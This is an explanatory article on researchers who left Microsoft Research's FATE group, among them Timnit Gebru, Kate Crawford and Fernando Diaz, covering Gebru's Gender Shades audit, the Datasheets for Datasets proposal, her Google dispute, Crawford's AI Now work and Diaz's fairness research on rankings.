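# Who has left Microsoft Research's FATE group, and where they went

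## What is the FATE group, and who counts as having left it?

FATE, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, is a group at Microsoft Research, the division of Microsoft whose staff publish openly and work apart from the product teams. Kate Crawford, Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz founded it in New York around 2015, and a sister team in Montréal followed in 2018. The group has never been large. Crawford counted four people in February 2018, and Microsoft's published list had eight names in May 2026. But other researchers have come for a year or two and moved on, including Timnit Gebru, who left a FATE postdoc (a fixed-term research job after the doctorate) for Google. It can be hard to tell who has left, because people belong to the group in several ways and a name can drop off a web page for reasons other than a new job.

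### What the group studies

Microsoft Research's FATE group says on its web page that it studies the "complex societal implications" of AI, machine learning and natural language processing. Its members draw on sociology, anthropology, media studies, political science and law, as well as fields that already combine computing with social science, such as human-computer interaction.

Wallach, a machine-learning researcher by training, explained the need for this mixture in a podcast interview from around the start of 2019, TWIML AI's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*. A machine-learning system picks up patterns in records of past decisions and reproduces them, including any discrimination in those decisions. If a police force trains a system on its arrest records to predict where crimes will happen, the designers are assuming that arrests in an area are a good measure of crime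 there. That assumption is false if officers have patrolled poorer neighborhoods more heavily. A criminologist might spot the mistake at once, but a programmer could check every line of the code without finding it. Wallach therefore wanted social scientists, lawyers and the people a system would affect to take part from the moment a team decides what to build, and she added that the right decision is sometimes not to build the system.

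Some of the group's early work brought the two sides together. Crawford described one such project on Microsoft's podcast in February 2018 (transcript in Microsoft Research 2018). She, Wallach, Solon Barocas and Aaron Shapiro reviewed the computer-science papers on bias and found that they dealt mostly with "allocative" harm, where a system denies someone a job, bail or credit. They also drew attention to "representational" harm, where a system demeans a group of people, even if it withholds nothing from them.

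In the other project, the researchers asked what it would mean for users to consent to software that constantly experiments on them. A traffic app, for example, cannot send every driver down the same street, so it gives some of them a slower route. A commuter loses a few minutes, but a parent driving a sick child to the hospital has much more at stake and no way to tell the app so.

### From New York to Montréal

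That second project also helps to date the group, because it shows the founders working together before Microsoft created FATE's web page on 20 March 2017, the date given in the page's publication record, Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017). All three founders, together with Barocas and Sarah Bird, wrote a paper on autonomous experimentation that Data & Society, a New York research institute, lists under October 2016. In the February 2018 podcast, Crawford described the group as "coming into its third year", which taken literally points to early 2016, and a little later as three years old, which points to early 2015. Wallach said in her interview that she had turned toward these questions about four years earlier, which also points to around 2015. This evidence can't date the group more exactly than "around 2015".

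At the time of the podcast, the New York lab had three other groups, which worked on machine learning, computational social science and algorithmic economics. Crawford said the founders had seen early on that large decision-making systems would raise concerns about whether their results were fair, and that someone would need to think about who is accountable for them.

By then Diaz had left for Spotify, where he was a director of research. On 22 June 2018, according to its news archive, Microsoft announced his return as head of a new FATE group in Montréal. The company's lab there had grown out of Maluuba, a startup it bought in 2017, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft hires former Spotify researcher to head Montreal AI group* (2018). Diaz told the broadcaster that he wanted to know, for example, how well the search engine Bing worked for particular demographic groups. In Microsoft Research's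 announcement, he cited the city's strength in AI as a reason for locating the work there. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Mila, the Québec AI institute, welcomed the group as an extension of Mila's ties with the lab. Luke Stark, who had held fellowships at Dartmouth and Harvard, was to join as a postdoc that summer.

The Montréal team did not get its own web page until 29 May 2020, according to the record for Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2020). Its members still called themselves "a new team" there. They described close work with the product groups behind Bing, Office and Xbox, and projects on automatic text generation, toxic and addictive behavior online, and the harms of information systems. The same record dates Microsoft's last edit of the page to 9 December 2025 and lists no researchers.

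### Ways of belonging

The group's core members are researchers whose jobs have no fixed end date. Their titles range from senior researcher to vice president, and a technical program manager has also been listed with them. When one of them leaves, it is because the researcher or the company made a decision. The researcher may have taken another offer, or the company may have cut the job, and the departure alone doesn't show which.

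A postdoc's exit is different because both sides agree to it at the start. For July 2017, the group offered a one-year contract in an advertisement that Barocas posted to a scholarly mailing list, Microsoft Research's *Postdoctoral Researcher position with the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics (FATE) group*. By the July 2022 intake, Microsoft Research was offering two years, and the role was "not to exceed two years". The terms for July 2026, in Microsoft Research's *PostDoc Researcher* (2026), set 30 June 2028 as the last possible day.

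In all three advertisements, Microsoft also encouraged applications from people who already had a professorship waiting, provided the university would let them start late. In the most recent, these candidates may choose a one-year stay. Because they arranged their next job before arriving, their leaving on time is no sign of a quarrel with Microsoft or disappointment with the work. Postdocs can also stay at the company when their term ends, as Su Lin Blodgett did after hers at the Montréal lab. She appears as a senior researcher on an old copy of the group's list from Microsoft Research.

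Interns stay for even less time. According to Microsoft's *Research Intern* (2025), the Montréal team's internships lasted 12 weeks, usually began in summer, and were open to students enrolled in a doctoral or law program. On its page of Microsoft Research's *Career opportunities*, the New York lab sought interns "to collaborate with members" of FATE, which suggests that interns worked alongside the group more than in it. It would be misleading to count interns who return to university in the fall as having left the group, because they have only finished their internships.

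The boundary is least clear with colleagues elsewhere in Microsoft. Wallach is a member of FATE and also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a team she founded in 2022 to measure the risks and capabilities of AI systems. The people section of Microsoft Research's *STAC* (2024) lists Barocas and Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who are both on FATE's own list, as "collaborators" rather than "members". It also lists Sarah Bird as a collaborator. She wrote the 2016 paper with the founders but is not on FATE's list of May 2026, so writing a paper with the group evidently does not make someone part of it.

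In the advertisement for July 2022, Microsoft named seven members in New York and described four people at FATE Montréal, including Alexandra Olteanu, as close collaborators. A later copy of the main list, Microsoft Research's *FATE*, includes Olteanu and Blodgett without distinguishing them from the New York researchers. Someone comparing the two documents without knowing about Montréal might conclude that Olteanu had newly joined, when only the way of listing people had changed.

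The Ethics and Society team, which Microsoft laid off in 2023, was separate from FATE. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the team was part of the company's artificial intelligence organization and helped tie Microsoft's AI principles to product design. It had already shrunk from 30 people to seven, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. FATE, which was in the research division, continued and was soon recruiting a postdoc for July 2024.

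### How to tell that someone has left

To show convincingly that someone left FATE, we need at least two dated documents, one that places them in the group and a later one that places them somewhere else. If we have only the first and no later record of them, we can conclude only that something changed afterward.

A dated copy of Microsoft's own list is the best evidence of whom the company regards as a member. The list on the FATE page, as recorded after an edit on 6 May 2026, contained Agathe Balayn, Barocas, Crawford, Wesley Deng, Miro Dudík, Darya Moldavskaya, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. Many other copies of the list have no date. People's job titles sometimes reveal the order of these copies, but not their years. For example, one copy lists Wallach as a "partner research manager" and Blodgett as a senior researcher, while others list Wallach as a vice president and Blodgett as a principal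 researcher, so the first is presumably older.

Someone missing from FATE's current list may still work at Microsoft. Matthew Vogel, a technical program manager, appears on an earlier copy of the list but not on the May 2026 one. STAC's team page lists Vogel as a member, but Microsoft last edited that page in January 2026, so it does not settle where Vogel was working by the spring. Still, the likelier explanation is that Vogel's main team was STAC and FATE's page stopped listing Vogel for that reason. Nothing here suggests that Vogel left Microsoft.

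Job advertisements help show who was in the group because Microsoft often named current researchers in them to attract applicants. The advertisement for July 2017 lists Crawford, Wallach and Barocas but not Diaz, which is consistent with his move to Spotify but doesn't show when he moved. These lists may be incomplete, since Microsoft wrote in 2017 that the group "includes" those three. Microsoft Research named seven researchers in the advertisement for July 2024 and none in the one for July 2026.

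The date on a job board can also mislead. One board dates its listing for the 2026 postdoc 28 March 2026, more than three months after Microsoft planned to start reading applications. Another dates its listing for the Montréal internship 3 December 2025. The internship listing is decent evidence that the team was seeking interns for 2026, but not that any arrived or that their prospective supervisors stayed.

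Affiliations on papers and conference programs usually give a person's employer but not their group, and they are hard to interpret when someone has two jobs. The 2017 advertisement listed Barocas as a member of FATE, but Crawford placed him at Cornell in her podcast a year later, as did the committee list for the field's main conference (ACM FAccT, *ACM FAT 2019 Committees*). A later Data & Society biography describes him as both a principal researcher in FATE and an adjunct professor at Cornell. The Cornell entries alone don't show whether he had left Microsoft and come back or had held both positions throughout. Crawford's Microsoft Research staff page lists a research professorship at the University of Southern California and a visiting chair in Paris alongside her Microsoft job, so a new university title is not in itself a sign that someone has left.

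People's own pages are often the most direct source for where they worked and the most likely place to find a reason for leaving, but they can be out of date. In *Timnit Gebru*, a biography on the site of the MIT alumni club MITCNC, Gebru writes that she is "currently" at Google and was previously a postdoc in FATE. The biography is still good evidence that she was in FATE, although its statement about Google went out of date years ago. When neither the researcher nor Microsoft has given a reason for an exit, the timing is not enough to establish one, even if the exit falls close to a round of layoffs or a public dispute.

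## What did Timnit Gebru do at Microsoft, and what followed?

Timnit Gebru is probably the best-known person to have left FATE, although she spent only about a year there. In that time she and Joy Buolamwini published Gender Shades, an audit (an outside test of deployed AI systems) that found commercial software often mistook darker-skinned women for men. She also worked with several FATE members on a standard way to document datasets. She moved to Google in 2018, lost her job there in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, and then founded her own institute.

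### A year in New York

Gebru came to FATE from Stanford, where she had worked on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For her doctorate, she and her collaborators identified 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs of 200 US cities and compared them with census and crime records. Pickup trucks, for example, were associated with more white residents, and vans with more crime. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru later began to wonder whether the crime records reflected biased policing. Wallach has raised the same concern about training software on arrests. Gebru's doctoral research tried to draw insights from data, and she wrote on a personal page from her early time at Google that at FATE she had studied the ethics of such projects, as well as algorithmic bias.

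The dates of her stay are approximate. She was a postdoc in New York at the end of 2017, and she joined Google in September 2018, according to CNN Business. These dates fit the one-year contract that FATE advertised for July 2017.

Gebru described the group in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) shortly after she lost her job at Google. She remembered "a lot of vocal women" at the New York lab, among them Wallach, Crawford and Wortman Vaughan, and said the men were supportive too. But there were hardly any women of color, and she knew of only two Black women in all of Microsoft Research. She had not decided what to do after the postdoc when two senior Google researchers suggested she work there. She wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google was opening an office in Accra, Ghana, which she hoped to help with. She did not mention any quarrel with Microsoft among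 her reasons for leaving.

### How the Gender Shades audit worked

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They first looked at the photo collections researchers used to test such software. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A system could misclassify all of those women and still score above 95%.

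They therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their portraits under licenses that allow reuse. The researchers chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and together cover both ends of the range of skin color. In the collection, 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

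Three people, including Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, then labeled every portrait by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) and which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because it is easy to be off by one type when judging from a photograph. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and include people with very different skin. The scale is also flawed, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. They based the gender labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the software had only two.

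The tests took place in April and May 2017 and covered products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The authors included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to do better on people from their own region. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group whose gender the software got wrong.

| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
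|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

In the study, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 20.8% for darker-skinned women, or about 56 mistakes on 270 women, and made no mistakes on some 385 lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only its overall accuracy on these portraits, 93.7%, would not have known about this gap. The often-quoted error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men are the maximums across the three systems, as Buolamwini and Gebru say in their abstract. The first is IBM's and the second is Face++'s.

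Poor photographs might have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. "Gender Shades" therefore examined South Africa separately, since its parliament had good, consistent portraits of members with many skin types. Microsoft's software still got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors in that group doesn't tell us much. But the software also made no errors on about 190 darker-skinned men, which makes it hard to blame either the photographs or dark skin alone. The paper suggested that the companies' training data may have contained too few faces with similar features or ways of presenting gender, but it couldn't test this because the companies did not say what data they had used.

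### Whose study was it?

Buolamwini started the Gender Shades project at MIT, and Gebru advised her and became her co-author. Some accounts divide the credit less accurately. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, called it a study by MIT researchers, which leaves out Gebru's employer. *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, a December 2020 tribute in The Gradient, presents it as work Gebru did as a Microsoft postdoc in partnership with Buolamwini.

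On MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, Buolamwini explains that the project began after face detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. After giving a talk about this, she tried her profile picture in four online demos of facial analysis. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, and she wanted to know whether the same thing would happen to other people. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, dates the start of the project to 2016 and describes it as the focus of her master's thesis.

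Buolamwini submitted that thesis, *Gender Shades*, on 10 August 2017. It already contained the parliamentary portraits and the tests of all three companies. In the acknowledgments she thanked Gebru for "bringing me into the world of computer vision" and for technical advice. Simonite also writes that Gebru advised her on publishing the results. Some of the figures changed between the thesis and the paper, so the analysis was evidently reworked. On her website, Poet of Code, Buolamwini says the thesis "formed the basis of two peer-reviewed publications".

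Gender Shades came out in February 2018 with Buolamwini as first author, and it lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research in New York. Microsoft was therefore paying a co-author of a study that found fault with a Microsoft product. But if Gebru started in July 2017, as the advertisement suggests, the testing was over before she arrived, and the study was not FATE's audit of its own company.

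### What Microsoft did about it

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in December 2017. In its reply, which MIT Media Lab reproduces, Microsoft said it had "already taken steps to improve the accuracy" of its software and was investing in research on bias. Face++ had not replied by early February.

On 26 June 2018, before Gebru started at Google, Microsoft announced an improved version of the product she had criticized in print as a FATE postdoc. The product team had collected more varied training photographs, revised its test data and adjusted the classifier. Microsoft said error rates had fallen by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for women overall. Wallach, one of FATE's founders, and her colleagues had advised the team on how to detect bias and what data to collect. The announcement did not name Gebru or Buolamwini, and it mentioned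 Gender Shades only in a link at the end.

In a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) used the same portraits to test the companies' software as it stood in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between Microsoft's highest and lowest group error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to about 1.5. The researchers also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company, neither of which was in the first study. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

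This seems to be fairly good evidence that naming companies in public makes them fix their products, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how fast they were improving.

IBM also told Buolamwini in its reply that it had been working on a more accurate version for nine months, so the work had begun before she sent the results. The second test used the same portraits as the first, so it doesn't show how well the new versions handled other photographs.

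Microsoft stopped offering gender guesses to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The company said that software of this kind could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. More accurate software would not remove those risks. Gebru had made a similar point in a 2019 interview quoted by The Gradient, saying that people who worry about equal error rates often forget to ask whether a task should exist at all.

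### Datasheets for Datasets

Gebru's other main project at FATE dealt with an earlier stage, choosing the data for a system. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining what is in it, how its creators collected it and what it is suitable for. The idea comes from electronics, where even a cheap component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Gebru knew these documents well from designing circuits at Apple before her doctorate.

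"Datasheets for Datasets" has seven authors, including Gebru, Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and Crawford. They posted the first draft on 23 March 2018. A later version lists Gebru under Google, but according to a footnote, much of the research took place while she and two other authors were at Microsoft.

A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about each stage of a dataset's life, from why it was created to how it is maintained. The creators have to say, for example, who paid for the data, whether the people in it consented, and whether there are tasks it should never be used for. "Datasheets for Datasets" words the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. It also advises against automating the process, so that the creators stop and think while they can still change what they are collecting.

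"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs. According to the datasheet, the collection was created to help researchers study whether two pictures show the same person in uncontrolled lighting, poses and backgrounds. The datasheet also has a question about which groups of people a dataset identifies and how large each group is. The answer matters a great deal for this collection, because 77.5% of the people in it are male and 83.5% are white, according to an estimate cited by Buolamwini and Gebru. A developer who knew that would be less impressed by a system that scored 97% on it.

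Gebru and her co-authors tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved them into other sections, such as those on collection and use. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

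By January 2020, according to Gebru and colleagues, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally, and some academics had published datasets with datasheets attached. Google had also released a shorter "data card" with one of its image collections. The idea caught on quickly, but the companies were still testing datasheets rather than using them routinely, and evidence from 2020 doesn't show how many teams fill them in today. Gebru and colleagues expected difficulties, because datasheets take time to write, they may reveal information that creates legal trouble for a company, and teams are unlikely to fill them in unless they fit into existing work.

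### The dispute at Google

At Google, Gebru led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it. The team grew to about 12 people. Gebru and Mitchell extended the datasheet idea to AI models with "model cards", which describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that her two years there were "just constant fighting", over the treatment of women and Black employees and over her own promotion to manager. She also said the company had watered down some of the team's earlier research results.

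The final dispute concerned a paper about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Gebru wrote the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, summarizes two of its concerns, that these models can reproduce racial, gender and other biases and that training them causes large carbon emissions. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

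In November 2020, a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. In Simonite's account, Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that the paper was too gloomy about the technology, with no requests for specific changes. She replied with six pages of explanation on 27 November, the deadline. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had done as she was told.

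On 1 December, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia turned down the offer on 2 December and wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed, citing the message to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a manager.

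Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google has maintained that she resigned. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote on Twitter (Fabiani, 2020, *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*). She had raised the possibility of leaving at a later date, on a condition, but Google ended her employment at once, so "fired" is the better description.

The reason for Gebru's departure from Google is harder to establish. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the paper was not good enough and that its authors had not followed the approval process, but Simonite reports that it had already passed internal review. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* records that a major conference on fairness in computing later published the paper, which counts against the complaint about quality. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship, but when MIT Technology Review asked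 her whether the paper was the real cause, she said she didn't know and doubted it was the only one. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company.

### DAIR and a book

In the same interview, Gebru said that ethics researchers at companies needed legal protection, and that the field needed more independent research funded by sources other than corporations and the US military. A year later she started an organization to do this kind of research, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, Perrigo (2022) describes meeting her in Boston 364 days after she lost her job, as she was preparing for this next stage of her career. Simon & Schuster's page for her first book, *Deep Unlearning*, describes her as DAIR's founder and executive director.

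Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru's AI Clarion Call* (2024) announced Gebru's book as *The View from Somewhere*, for publication in fall 2026. That title recalls her complaint that scientists learn to write as if they had no point of view, "the view from nowhere". The book is now called *Deep Unlearning* and is due on 16 February 2027. Brittle Paper's *Ethiopian-Born Computer Scientist Timnit Gebru's Debut Book Deep Unlearning Is Now Available* (2026), which reported that readers could pre-order it, describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, covering her work at Apple, Microsoft and Google.

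## Did the three founders stay?

Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach stayed, and Microsoft listed both as members of FATE in May 2026. Crawford has also long held university posts and used to co-direct an institute that criticizes the technology industry. The third founder, Fernando Diaz, left Microsoft twice, for Spotify in 2017 and for Google in 2020, and now works for both Google and Carnegie Mellon University.

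### Is Crawford still at Microsoft?

*Kate Crawford*, the biography on Crawford's website, doesn't mention a current job at Microsoft, so a visitor could easily think she had left. It lists her professorship at the University of Southern California (USC), her visiting chair at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and two fellowships for 2026, and includes FATE among the institutes she co-founded.

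Other recent biographies do mention a Microsoft position. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Kate Crawford*, a page about one of the 2026 fellowships, and MWC Barcelona's *Kate Crawford*, a conference biography, both describe her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Hosts often print whatever text a speaker sends them, and neither page has an exact date. The list that Microsoft edited on 6 May 2026 is therefore still the best evidence, and it included her. The gap in her own biography doesn't outweigh it.

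### Crawford and the AI Now Institute

Before AI Now existed, Crawford was simultaneously a principal researcher at Microsoft, a visiting professor at MIT and a senior fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute, according to Data & Society's *Kate Crawford*. In July 2016 the institute and the White House held a public symposium called "AI Now", which Crawford chaired with Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group.

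Crawford and Whittaker had met on a bus to a conference, Whittaker recalled in Recode's April 2019 interview *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* Whittaker had worked on large measurement systems at Google and had watched people feed data she knew to be faulty into AI. Crawford had reached similar conclusions as an academic.

About 100 experts spent the day of the symposium in a closed workshop before a public evening program, according to the AI Now Institute. They discussed AI's effects on inequality, labor, health care and ethics over the next five to ten years. In a speech quoted in NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), Crawford asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks.

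In 2017 Crawford and Whittaker turned the event into a permanent institute at the university, called AI Now. Six of the university's schools supported it, and the American Civil Liberties Union was a partner, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. One early study looked at 13 places in the United States where the police were under legal orders because of biased or unlawful practices. Crawford told Recode that in several of them, data from those practices had gone into crime-prediction software, and that Chicago was one of the clearest cases. Wallach used much the same problem to explain why FATE needed social scientists.

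In January 2019, Crawford was co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research professor at New York University and a Microsoft researcher, according to *Kate Crawford* (2019), a biography from the Berlin arts center HKW. It is unclear when she stopped co-directing the institute. By late 2026, its executive directors were Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. Its team page listed Whittaker as chief advisor and did not list Crawford.

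The start of her USC post is also hard to date. USC Annenberg, the university's communication school, announced it in an undated notice that calls her the author of *Atlas of AI*, so she probably joined around 2021, when the book came out, or later. She kept her Microsoft post after joining USC. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Crawford*, written in 2025 or later, lists both posts.

### *Atlas of AI* and later work

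In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford argues that AI is material, not something that exists only in "the cloud". According to the Weizenbaum Institute's summary of the book, AI depends on natural resources, energy, global supply chains and human labor. A voice assistant, for example, needs metals for the device, electricity for the servers that interpret speech, and people to label recordings for training, none of which its users see. The phrase "an industry of extraction", from the introduction to a conversation with Crawford on AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2021), sums up the argument well.

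Before the book, in *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), she and the artist Vladan Joler drew a large diagram of the whole life cycle of an Amazon Echo.

Crawford also argues that AI systems are not neutral, because people choose the data and categories, and these choices affect how institutions treat other people. In the journal Nature, she called for regulating systems that are said to recognize emotions. She told Recode that bias was only one problem, and that sometimes the question was whether to use AI for a task at all, "even if it works".

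Her more recent work continues both arguments. She leads Knowing Machines, a group of scientists, artists and legal scholars who study how developers train AI systems. She and Joler made *Calculating Empires*, an artwork that traces the relationship between technology and power since 1500. It opened in Milan in 2023 and won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Crawford also sits on a council that advises the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, on AI.

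### Can a technology company's employee lead its critics?

AI Now has often criticized companies and government agencies for using AI in policing and surveillance, according to Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019). Yet in its first two years, one of its leaders worked for Microsoft and the other for Google. An employer can tell a critic to stop, and a critic who fears this may soften her criticism of the company without being told to. Employing her may also make the company look more open to criticism, even if it ignores what she writes.

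Whittaker and Crawford saw this last danger in other settings too, and used the term "ethics washing" for the advisory boards that companies set up after scandals. Whittaker told Recode that she would want to know whether such a board could cancel a product, whether anyone recorded if the company followed its advice, and who chose the members. A researcher at Microsoft can publish her findings, which a member of a company's advisory board often can't, but her job doesn't let her veto products either.

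AI Now was open about the arrangement. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) lists "Microsoft Research" beside Crawford's name and "Google Open Research" beside Whittaker's, and *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) does the same. Microsoft includes the 2017 report among its researchers' publications, with a note that the recommendations reflect AI Now's views. These disclosures let readers take the conflict of interest into account but didn't remove it.

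In the Recode interview, Kara Swisher asked Whittaker how she had come to start AI Now while at a company that "pretty much controls AI". Whittaker said she was there for AI Now that day but had "a dual affiliation". Later she said that critics inside a company are close enough to the technology to know where it fails, which is probably the best argument for having them there. Crawford added that employees who disclose problems need protection and should be able to unionize.

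In the interview, Crawford criticized several products by name, including Amazon's abandoned résumé scanner and HireVue's software for analyzing job interviews, but she did not single out any from Microsoft, her employer. She did say that communities should be able to refuse facial recognition, which Microsoft was selling at the time. One conversation, in which Swisher chose most of the topics, is too little to show whether Crawford was holding back.

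Whittaker's arrangement broke down later that month. She and her colleague Claire Stapleton had helped lead a mass walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment, and they now accused the company of retaliating. Fortune (2019) reported Whittaker's claim that she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now. Google denied retaliating. VentureBeat's *How Google treats Meredith Whittaker is important to potential AI whistleblowers* discussed what protection employees had if they spoke out about AI ethics.

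She left in July 2019, after 13 years. In a farewell note, reproduced in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she wrote that she was committed to AI Now and that Google "isn't a place where I can continue this work". She had also organized a protest against Google, so it is hard to tell how much AI Now had to do with her leaving. But if her account is right, an employee who criticizes the company can continue that work only as long as the company agrees.

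Microsoft seems to have agreed for a long time. Crawford kept her job through several years at AI Now and after publishing *Atlas of AI*. This is good evidence that the company tolerates criticism of the industry from a senior researcher, though we can't know what she would have written without a Microsoft salary.

AI Now has since tightened its funding rules. The institute, which has been independent since mid-2022, says it accepts no corporate donations, including from the technology companies it studies. Foundations fund its work, generally without tying their grants to particular projects. The institute also says that no past or present funder or affiliated institution may dictate its research topics or findings. These rules apply to gifts to the institute and do not mention outside jobs, so it is unclear whether they would have prevented Crawford from leading it while Microsoft paid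 her.

Foundation money attracts criticism too. *AI Now Institute*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, names the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network as funders and describes them as left-of-center. This criticism concerns the institute's politics and doesn't suggest that the foundations sell the products AI Now examines.

Timnit Gebru would go further than AI Now's rules. In June 2026, she repeated to Scientific American her view that research should not depend on corporations or the military. She was talking about science in general, not Crawford. But if she is right, an employer's tolerance is not enough, because the company still decides whom to hire and keep.

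### Diaz leaves twice

Fernando Diaz's career is easier to date because his CV of 12 March gives the months of each job (Diaz, 2026). He joined Microsoft Research in New York in May 2012, after four years at Yahoo, and left for Spotify in March 2017. There he expanded a team from three people in one location to about 25 in three locations.

He was back at Microsoft by June 2018, this time in Montréal. According to Microsoft Research, the promise of considerable freedom to work on a wide range of problems attracted him. He led FATE Montréal and also became the lab's assistant research director, helping oversee about 25 researchers.

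Diaz's second stay lasted just over two years. He left in July 2020, two months after FATE Montréal got its own web page, and started at Google in Montréal that September. His CV lists no reason for either departure from Microsoft. In April 2023 he moved to Google's Pittsburgh office, and that August or September he became a tenured associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, in the same city.

In March 2026 he held both the professorship and the Google job, so, like Crawford, he worked for both a university and a large technology company. He had also been an adjunct professor at McGill University in Montréal since January 2019. Mila's *Fernando Diaz* also lists him as an affiliate member of the institute, so he has kept some ties to the city.

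### Fairness in search and recommendation

Throughout these moves, Diaz has studied how search engines and recommendation systems choose what to show people. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), he, Wallach and four colleagues examined whether a search engine satisfies some groups of users more than others. At Spotify he worked on the trade-off between giving listeners what they want and treating content suppliers fairly.

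One of Diaz's main ideas since then is exposure, which is how much attention a ranking gives each item. Suppose two articles are equally relevant to a search, and everyone looks at the first result but only half go on to the second. If the system always uses the same order, one article reaches all the users and the other reaches half. If it orders them at random, each reaches 75% on average. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), he and four colleagues developed a way to measure this kind of fairness, using models of how far people read down a page.

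A system can pass such a test and still treat groups of users differently. A job site might give every advertisement a fair amount of attention overall but show the best-paid jobs mostly to men. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022), by Diaz and four colleagues, therefore considers groups of both users and items. Diaz's Google Research page reproduces the abstract, which describes the possible harms as "allocative" and "representational", a distinction that Crawford, Wallach and others had drawn at FATE.

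With the music scholar Georgina Born and others, Diaz has also studied how recommendations affect a shared culture. Most systems try to please each user separately. The researchers proposed measuring "commonality", or how far recommendations make a whole population familiar with a chosen kind of work, such as films by women. A system that shows those films only to people who already like them would score poorly. The researchers compared more than 20 recommendation algorithms on films and found that commonality captured something the usual measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. Diaz and Born have since written about music recommendation from the viewpoint of public service media, in an essay listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Fernando Diaz*.

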